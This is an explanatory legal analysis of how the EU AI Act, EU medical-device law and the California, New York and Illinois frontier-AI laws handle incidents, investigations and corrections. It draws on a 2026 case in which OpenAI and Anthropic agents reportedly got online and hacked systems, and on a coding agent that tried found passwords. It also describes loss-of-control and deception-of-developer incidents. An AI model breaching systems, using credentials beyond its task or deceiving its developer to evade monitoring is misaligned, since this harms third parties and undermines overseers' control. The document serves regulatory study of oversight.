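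The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's parameters and the servers that run it, and at least the same access as the developer's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. The AI Office could therefore test the coding agent on tasks with passwords it could access, and the developer could not tune the model to those tasks.

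The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because the groups with the most experience of investigating AI models often gained it by working with those companies.

Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" measures, but it can fine a provider that does not comply. The general power to request compliance in the European Commission's *Article 93* covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and EU representatives, and not Article 55, which contains the incident and risk duties. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

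The Act's preamble cannot add Article 55 to a provision that omits it. The preamble, reproduced by Springlex, does suggest a broader power, because it describes requests for measures as a way to enforce the obligations in general. But if a developer never files an incident report, the Commission would be safer demanding the missing information under Article 91 or fining the breach.

The Act does not expressly require the Commission to evaluate a model before restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The Commission would still have to explain why a milder measure was not enough. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in general product law, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before the Commission issues an order.

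The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before the Commission does this, so commitments could be the fastest way to an enforceable correction. However, the Commission might accept a remedy before anyone has established the cause. The implementing regulation reduces this danger by letting the Commission reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures prove ineffective or the systemic risk changes significantly.

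The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Unlike with fines for high-risk systems, small companies have no lower maximum, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could in theory be fined almost four times its turnover. But the fine must be proportionate, and Article 101 also requires the European Commission to take into account commitments made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

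The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The provider can then see the documents cited in the findings, though only its outside lawyers and experts may see most of the confidential material. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

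In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to an interest such as health or safety, and initial evidence of a breach. A provider might challenge this power because it appears in the implementing regulation and not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the Act.

### The first test, from July to December 2026

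- **31 July:** The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- **2 August:** The Commission's enforcement powers took effect.
- **Late August:** The Commission used them for the first time, as the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some questions concerned safety and security, others copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.
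- **7 September:** When Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed OpenAI's incident report with his "tick-box" warning, he added that a provider must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures you are aiming to take".
- **11 September:** Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their models under control. He noted that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model.
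- **9 October:** The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on how well developers can still monitor their models, according to the European Commission.
- **14 October:** Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays its account that they had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.
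- **24 November:** Uuk summarised the Commission's questions. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices.
- **4 December:** Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

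In early December, the Commission was legally still at the first of the four steps. The question about changed practices matters most for corrective action because it covers what the companies did after the incidents. An unsatisfactory answer could justify an evaluation.

### What the Commission would have to prove

**A late or missing report** looks easiest to prove because it depends mostly on dates. The Commission would need to show that the event was a serious incident, when the company became aware of it, and that it then delayed reporting. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on about 20 July, so the Code gave it until about 25 July to report. The wiki case is harder because the delay matters only if OpenAI had a duty to report. Its leaders reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident.

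*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a passage in the Code under which reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so the Commission cannot treat a report as one. This rule is sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason not to report borderline cases.

**An inadequate risk assessment** is the theory Bloomberg's sources suggested. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could argue that this includes dangerous internal tests, but the companies would rely on the exemptions for research and testing. The Commission would then have to show what the provider knew and what its assessment left out.

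OpenAI's own timeline would help the Commission because it shows that agents had got online weeks before the breach, and a company can hardly call a risk unforeseeable when it has already happened. OpenAI could reply that the people who saw the early signs did not understand them. That might rebut a claim of intent, but would be a weak defence against negligence.

Inadequate corrective measures would probably be the hardest case to enforce. Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to report possible corrective measures but does not expressly require it to carry them out. The Commission would have to either rely on the separate duty to mitigate systemic risk, or evaluate the model, request a specific measure, and fine the provider for ignoring the request. The second route takes longer, but it makes compliance easier to judge because the provider knows exactly what it had to do.

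Timing is a problem for all three theories. The Act's duties applied in July, but Article 101 did not apply until 2 August. OpenAI could object that EU law does not allow a penalty that was unavailable at the time of the conduct. That would be a serious objection to a fine for a report that was a few days late in July, but it would not protect a company whose risk assessment or safeguards were still inadequate after 2 August.

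### Judging a correction without a precedent

No Commission decision yet explains what an adequate correction is. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, and it has not yet had to decide. The Act doesn't set a standard either, and under the Code the developer initially decides when an incident is resolved. If the AI Office settles its doubts in a confidential dialogue, other developers will learn little from it. The first binding commitments could provide a model, but Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish them.

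Until then, the AI Office can check whether a measure works. A new policy document proves little, so it should ask for results:

| Measure | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Staff pause a test if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Times of every severe alert and the response, plus an unannounced drill |
| The company monitors internal agents | The share of planted violations that the monitoring catches |
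| Test instructions define which systems an agent may attack | Replays of the original incident with the old and new instructions |
| The company retrains the model | Results on new tasks that its engineers have not seen |

The AI Office should also check whether a correction reaches every model with the same fault. A developer corrects very little if it repairs the test environment for one model but trains the next one in the old environment.

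A company could reasonably object to being judged by a standard that it learns about only afterwards. The AI Office can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a test and a passing score. For example, it could ask the coding agent's developer for a thousand replays and accept the repair only if the agent tries a found password in fewer than ten of them. However, the developer may optimise for a fixed target and neglect similar faults, so the AI Office would need to keep some of its tests secret.

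### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

Article 93 allows the recall of a model but does not define the term, and Article 3 defines it only for AI systems. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, a recall would mean blocking access.

Such a recall would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach. The model mainly responsible was internal, so OpenAI had no customers to recall it from. Taking OpenAI's commercial models off the EU market would put pressure on the company, but the tests could continue. The Commission would probably have to show that the commercial models had the same fault before it could call a recall necessary.

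A developer cannot disable downloaded copies of its model on computers it cannot reach. If 3,000 companies have copied the model's parameters to their own computers, the developer can remove the files from its website, ask hosting platforms to do the same, and warn the companies it knows about. It can also publish the files' hashes so that others can recognise them, but compressing or retraining the model changes the hash.

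The Commission cannot use Article 93 to order all 3,000 companies to delete their copies, because the article covers only providers of general-purpose models. Some companies that have modified the model heavily might qualify as providers. National authorities may also be able to stop particular high-risk systems built on the model. Copies outside the EU would stay in use.

Article 3 defines recall as measures that *aim* to end use, so a developer that has taken every realistic step could claim to have complied while thousands of copies still run. That is probably the only workable reading, because the law can't sensibly require the impossible. The Commission could still demand proof that the developer sent the warnings and removed the files. For open-weight models, the interim power to keep a model off the market is more useful than the power to recall it, provided the Commission acts before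 the developer publishes the parameters.

### Whether the AI Office can do the job

Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the AI Office's legal reach extends to developers based in the US, and that obstructing an investigation can lead to a fine even if the company has broken no other rule. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers internal tests, but the Commission can ask questions before settling this. For instance, it needs to know whether the model behind an incident came from the same training run as a commercial one to decide whether the Act applies.

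The EU's access to models has also improved. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, when the Commission could not yet fine companies for refusing. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees to report suspected violations, which could reveal incidents that companies chose not to report.

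Staffing is the weakest point. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). METR and Redwood's three investigators had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts from a single incident. The AI Office's 40 safety staff also have to read Model Reports and supervise other developers, so they cannot carry out many investigations of that kind.

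The AI Office can get help from outside evaluators and from the 60 experts on the Scientific Panel. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* describes the panel's appointment. Most of the panel's members have other jobs, however. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

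Industry, by contrast, worries that the Commission may use broad powers without enough safeguards. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, said in April that the draft rules for evaluations and fines needed "significant improvements". Access to a model's parameters is a security risk, since a leak from the Commission or one of its experts could do more damage than the incident under investigation. The final rules require experts to maintain security protocols. The AI Office can reduce the risk further by testing models on the developer's servers, as long as the developer cannot interfere.

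The AI Office's present staff can probably check deadlines, compare a report with the logs and test a few important repairs. They would struggle to find the root cause of a complex incident without the developer's cooperation. The Commission also has to expect US retaliation if it fines an American AI developer, because President Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July.

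## Medical devices that contain AI: which duties apply

Medical device manufacturers already have to follow the rules on incident reporting and correction, which EU law calls vigilance, in the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745. These rules have applied since May 2021 and cover devices that contain AI. If an AI tool in a hospital injures a patient now, its manufacturer must report the injury, even though the AI Act's high-risk rules for such products start only in August 2028. Regulation (EU) 2017/746 contains nearly identical rules for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue.

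### From incident to correction

Under Article 2(65) of the Medical Device Regulation, an incident is serious if it "led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. This includes near misses. For example, a tool might read brain scans and move suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's queue. If it overlooks a stroke, the manufacturer has to report the incident even if a radiologist happens to notice the stroke in time.

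Article 87 sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious public health threat, ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 15 days for everything else. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. The period starts on the day the first employee or representative of the manufacturer receives the information, according to MDCG 2023-3, the vigilance guidance that the national device authorities agreed on in the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). The period therefore runs even while a complaint sits unread in a sales department.

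Article 88 covers problems too minor to report individually. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents, or of expected side effects, if the increase could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. It must set the expected rate and the statistical method in advance. If the stroke tool normally rejects 2% of scans as unreadable, the manufacturer should expect 20 rejections in a month with 1,000 scans. Chance alone would produce 35 or more rejections in fewer than one such month in 500, so a count that high suggests that something has changed, perhaps a hospital's scanner.

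After reporting a serious incident, the manufacturer must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and send the authority a final report with its conclusions (Article 89). If devices already in use need correcting, the manufacturer takes a field safety corrective action, which can be anything from a new warning to a recall. It must report this action before starting it, except in urgent cases.

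The manufacturer also sends users a field safety notice. The notice must identify the device, explain the malfunction "without understating the level of risk" and state what users should do. The manufacturer normally shows the authority a draft first, and it must enter the final notice in a database that the public can search.

Articles 83 to 86 require the manufacturer to collect data throughout the device's life and use them to update the assessment of benefits and risks behind its original decision to sell the device. The manufacturer must also write a safety update at least once a year for devices in the two highest risk classes, IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa devices. The Code's Model Report serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models, but device manufacturers must write their updates even if the device has not changed.

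### What the AI Act adds for devices

The AI Act does not cover every device that contains AI. In June 2025, the MDCG and the AI Board published joint guidance on how the Act overlaps with medical device law, which the European Commission announced in *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). According to OpenRegulatory's summary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk AI systems, and the Act does not change their class under device law. Manufacturers may build the Act's controls into their existing quality management and monitoring if they still meet both sets of requirements in full.

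Article 73(9) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for providers with equivalent reporting duties, but people can disagree about which duties are equivalent. Paragraph 10 is clearer for devices because it names the two device regulations. In the text reproduced by Springlex, it limits AI Act reports on devices to Article 3(49)(c), which covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the Commission's draft guidance the same way, with harm to health reported only under sector-specific law.

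The two laws together leave a gap because device law covers only health and paragraph 10 removes the AI Act's other categories. If a laboratory robot floods a building and destroys expensive equipment, but the fault could not have hurt anyone, the manufacturer probably does not have to report it under either law.

Paragraph 10 also does not reduce the reporting duties of the developer of a general-purpose model inside a device. If the model carries systemic risk and contributed to a patient's death, its developer may have to report to the AI Office under Article 55, even if the device manufacturer has already reported the death to another authority.

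The start date for some devices is less certain than it seems from the Omnibus. Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and the rules for Annex III uses start in December 2027, eight months before those for products. A triage tool that is also a medical device falls into both categories, so its manufacturer should plan for the earlier date.

### Two definitions compared

| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, Article 73 |
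|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death; serious deterioration in health; serious public health threat | Death or serious harm to health; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Harm that was only possible | Included | Not included |
| Kind of fault | Malfunction, declining performance, user error caused by the design, inadequate information, undesirable side effect | "Incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system |
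| Causal link that requires an immediate report | Established or "reasonably possible" | Established or a "reasonable likelihood" |
| Corrective action | Removes the cause of an actual or potential fault; a field safety corrective action reduces the risk of a serious incident in devices on the market | Not defined; Article 20 lists repair, withdrawal, disabling and recall |
| Warning to users | Public field safety notice with prescribed content | Provider informs deployers; no prescribed form or publication |

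Device law and the AI Act differ slightly on causation. If a doctor thinks it possible but unlikely that a late alert worsened a patient's condition, that could be enough to meet the causation test under device law. Under the AI Act, a provider could argue that the link must be likely. Both laws include indirect harm.

Lawmakers clearly drew on device law when they drafted Article 73. Both set deadlines of two, ten and 15 days and allow an incomplete first report. Article 73's rule against altering the system before informing the authorities repeats Article 89 of the Medical Device Regulation almost word for word. Article 20 of the AI Act likewise follows device manufacturers' duty to correct, withdraw or recall a faulty product.

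Article 73 leaves out the reporting duties that reveal a problem before it causes serious harm. It does not require providers to report near misses or trends, or to report in case of doubt. It also does not require a public notice or a final report, although the Commission's template provides for a final report. A provider whose monitoring shows errors rising slowly need not tell an authority unless the system presents a risk.

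The narrower duty is defensible. Device authorities have decades of experience and deal with a limited set of harms, while an AI authority would receive trend reports about hiring, lending and policing, with no agreed error rates to compare them with. But AI errors are often individually minor and noticeable only in large numbers, so trend reporting is more useful for AI than for most devices.

### A stroke tool that misses more women

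Suppose a Dutch company launches the stroke tool in October 2028, when both laws apply. Its instructions state that the tool misses 9% of strokes. On Monday 5 March 2029, a hospital in Munich tells the company that the tool left a woman's scan in the normal queue. Her treatment started two hours late, and she is permanently paralysed on one side.

The company should report the missed stroke. It could argue that nothing has malfunctioned, because it disclosed that the tool misses some strokes, but the Medical Device Regulation exempts only expected side effects, and a missed stroke is not naturally described as a side effect of reading a scan. The argument would be easier to make under the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which exempts expected erroneous results that the manufacturer has documented and quantified.

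A week later, a group of hospitals sends the results of a review of 400 confirmed strokes:

| | Strokes | Missed by the tool | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Women | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| All patients | 400 | 36 | 9% |

The overall figure matches the one in the instructions. The company would not have had to file a trend report under Article 88 if it had tracked only this figure, and an engineer checking for declining accuracy would have found no decline. If the tool were equally good for both sexes, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 such reviews. The instructions are now also inadequate, because a doctor who reads "9%" will trust the tool too much with female patients. Inadequate information alone counts as an incident under device law.

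The company then owes the following reports:

| What it knows | Report | Latest date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March: one patient paralysed | Serious incident, device law | 20 March, or 15 March if its risk analysis did not anticipate such harm | German device authority |
| 12 March: more strokes missed in women | Serious incidents, device law | 27 March, or 14 March if this is a serious public health threat | Device authorities of the countries where the incidents occurred |
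| 12 March: the same finding | Breach of fundamental-rights obligations, AI Act | 27 March, or 14 March for a widespread infringement | The authority that each country concerned has chosen for such reports |
| Decision to correct the tool | Field safety corrective action, device law | Before the action, unless it is urgent | Device authorities of the Netherlands and of every country where the company takes the action |

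Missing a stroke is the tool's most obvious risk, so the company's risk analysis presumably anticipated it. But the analysis may not have anticipated why the tool would miss one, and the company gains little by waiting the extra five days. Many of the other 35 patients may have been unharmed, but their cases still count if a delay might have harmed them. The authority can agree to receive similar incidents in periodic summaries instead of one by one.

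It is harder to decide whether the AI Act requires a report. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in access to services, including indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without good reason. The company might answer that women's blood vessels are narrower on average and that radiologists also miss more of these strokes. That would be a defence if the gap were unavoidable, but not if the company had trained the tool mostly on scans of men. The Commission's draft also includes a condition that the breach be large-scale, which a tool used in dozens of hospitals probably meets. If the company is still unsure on 14 March, it should file an incomplete report.

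The company, rather than the hospital or the authority, issues the field safety notice. The notice should go to every hospital that uses the tool, including those that have seen no problem, and tell staff to stop relying on the tool's ranking for all patients. Telling staff to distrust the ranking only for women, though simpler on paper, would mix ranked and unranked scans in one queue, which could lead to new mistakes. Because the danger is immediate, the company can send the notice without waiting for comments on a draft.

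### Whether the repair needs approval

The company can switch off the ranking and send the notice without asking the notified body that certified the device. It has to ask before retraining the model, because retraining could change how well the tool detects strokes in every patient.

How much approval a software change needs depends on the device's class. Software belongs in class III if doctors use its output for decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm, which on a literal reading includes stroke triage. MDCG guidance on software, however, would probably put a tool that only sets priorities in class IIb. In class III, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance before the manufacturer supplies the new version. For a class IIb tool of this kind, the notified body approves substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices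 it covers, and examines technical files by sampling. The company should assume that retraining needs to go to the notified body in either class, and should get the notified body's written agreement if it concludes otherwise.

Correcting a line of code that misread the patient's sex would normally not need approval, if tests show that nothing else has changed. Lowering the score at which the tool raises an alert is a less clear case. It would catch more strokes in women, but the additional false alarms would push other urgent patients down the queue, so even this small change could affect safety.

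A further question under the AI Act is whether the change is a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment. For devices, the notified body answers both questions in one procedure. The joint guidance also covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*). If the company had described in its first application how it would retrain the tool and which results the new version must reach for men and women, it could supply the repair much sooner.

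Device law has no general exemption for urgent repairs. A national authority can allow a device onto its market without the usual assessment in the interest of patient safety, but only on a justified request. Switching off a triage tool is nearly always quicker, since radiologists can go back to reading scans in the order doctors request.

### How well vigilance works for software and AI

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes individual incident reports. European authorities publish field safety notices but keep most reports confidential. The US rules differ in detail (manufacturers ordinarily have 30 days to report), but they depend on the same chain of people noticing a problem and passing it on.

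That chain has long been weak. *Medical Devices* (US General Accounting Office, 1986) found that fewer than 1% of the device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made hospital reporting compulsory a few years later, so the figure doesn't indicate today's rate, but it does show how little a voluntary system can capture. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers had filed 71% on time and 9% more than six months after learning of the event. Another 15% or so lacked usable dates. The study could not count reports that manufacturers never filed.

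*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning, from 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 16% described harm and 66% described a hazard that could have caused it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident would have excluded most of these reports. Problems with the data entering the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in using the device made up 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device itself.

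These shares reflect only the problems that people notice and report. A blurred image is easy to see, but no single case can show that a stroke tool performs worse for women, and a hospital may record the missed stroke as a radiologist's error. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined FDA reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness.

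Recalls give a somewhat better picture because they record decisions to act. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-authorised AI devices with the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial.

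In the US, "recall" includes software corrections at the customer's site, so the 182 recalls were not necessarily all product removals. A device without recalls may be no safer than one with them, because it may have few users or a manufacturer that does not look for faults. The early timing of the recalls is the most useful finding for the EU, because it suggests that many faults were present when the devices went on sale and that the first year of use deserves closer monitoring than later years.

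### What the Omnibus changed and what is still a proposal

The Omnibus, now in force, exempted machinery from most of the AI Act by moving it to Section B of Annex I, but left medical devices in Section A. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany and regrets that devices did not get one. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the saving for a typical small manufacturer is up to €600,000 in the first year. This estimate concerns duplicate conformity assessments and does not measure the cost of incident reports.

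The dispute has since moved to the revision of the device regulations. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would also put medical devices in Section B. It would extend the ordinary deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, while keeping the shorter deadlines for deaths and public health threats. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted on its position, which RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes as largely retaining the proposal. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, so the changes are not yet binding. According to a July article in Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026), their negotiations could start at the end of the year.

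TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and MedTech Europe's members pay for them. The two sides are closer than their press releases suggest, because MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supports keeping the requirements on human oversight, data and logging, as long as manufacturers prove compliance through the device procedure. BVMed's *KI-Meldepflichten für Medizinprodukte vollständig in MDR-Prozesse integrieren* (2025), from the German device industry, asks for incident reports to be handled through MDR processes as well.

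A single report would be sensible, because the stroke company would otherwise describe the same 36 missed strokes to two authorities in several countries. But a move to Section B would also end the direct application of Article 73. The duty to report breaches of fundamental rights would then end too, unless lawmakers write an equivalent into device law. This would matter little in the stroke case, since device law already requires a report whenever a delay might harm a patient. It would matter more for a skin-cancer app that rejects most photographs of dark skin and sends those patients to a clinic. If the clinic sees them promptly, their health may never be at risk, and the rejections would count as minor incidents at most under device law.

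## Incident duties in California, New York and Illinois

Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires an AI developer to report an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in two stages, in January 2027 and January 2028.

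All three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. None expressly requires a developer to find the cause, correct the fault or revise its risk assessment afterwards. A developer may still have to do these things if it has promised to in its published safety framework.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The laws cover frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

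New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident almost unchanged. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
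- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Property includes intangible property, so lost data could count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

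A developer that has lost control of a model has to report even a single injury, such as a cyclist's broken arm after an escaped agent tampers with traffic lights. But the laws don't define loss of control. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions and the user is injured, the developer could argue that it never lost control. The event might then be a serious incident in the EU but not reportable in California.

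### California: a short report within 15 days

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report. It therefore doesn't have to tell the state if it discovers the cause of the incident after filing.

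If a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this duty applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, which leaves a serious gap. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's network and could switch off equipment that patients need. If nobody has been hurt and the agent has not deceived its developer, SB 53 does not require a warning, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

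The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and can pass them to other public bodies. SB 53 gives it no power to order an investigation or a repair. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in January 2027.

California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't face this penalty. Because size depends on revenue, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue could miss the reporting deadline without risking the fine.

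SB 53 does mention an investigation in its whistleblower rules. Large developers must let employees who work on incident risks report dangers anonymously, and must update them monthly on "the status of the large frontier developer's investigation" and any action taken. The rule implies that the company will look into an employee's warning, but it sets no standard for investigating incidents.

### New York: 72 hours and room for stricter rules

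Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It applies to frontier models that developers build, release or operate at least partly in New York. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, and the 24-hour rule is the same as California's.

The final text contains two starting points for the 72-hour reporting period. One is the developer's determination that a critical safety incident has occurred. Hochul's earlier memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only this one, which would have let a company delay its report by delaying its determination. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* adds a second, the moment when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an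 incident has occurred.

Suppose engineers find logs on Monday showing that an escaped model injured someone, but a committee doesn't classify the event until Friday. The report is due on Thursday, not the following Monday. The second starting point would be almost useless if the word "or" let the developer choose the later date, though a developer could argue for that reading.

The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, this office may adopt rules that add reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". It could use this power to make developers explain what caused an incident and what they changed afterwards. However, the power concerns reporting and publication, so the office probably could not require developers to make repairs.

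Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law has lower fines than the original proposal and omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

### Illinois: the same report, and later an audit

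The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The period starts when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The developer must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The fines for large developers match New York's.

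Most of the Illinois law applies from 1 January 2027, but its rules on frameworks and audits start a year later, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require developers to report incidents but not to have a framework describing how they handle them. The largest developers will already need such a framework under the California and New York laws.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first state with such a requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, a date meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

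### Duties that depend on the company's own promises

All three laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, updates the framework and responds to critical safety incidents. This can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Compare two possible promises:

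| Published promise | What the developer must do after an incident |
|---|---|
| "We respond appropriately to critical safety incidents." | Almost any response will comply |
| "Within 30 days of any confirmed break-in by our models, we identify the causes and review the affected risk assessment." | Investigate and reassess by a fixed date |

The second developer could be fined for skipping the investigation, even if the break-in was too minor to report to the state, while the first realistically could not. This gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. New York reduces this incentive slightly by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California and Illinois require only a description of the developer's approach.

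Developers must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". An incident does not automatically require an earlier review, though the framework must describe any criteria that trigger an update. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a promise after an incident, as long as it disclosed the change, but this would not excuse an earlier failure to keep the promise.

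Two other duties may reveal whether an incident changed a company's view of a risk. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a substantially modified model, which could include one retrained after an incident. Neither duty requires a company to begin a new assessment in response to an incident.

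### How an audit could test whether anything changed

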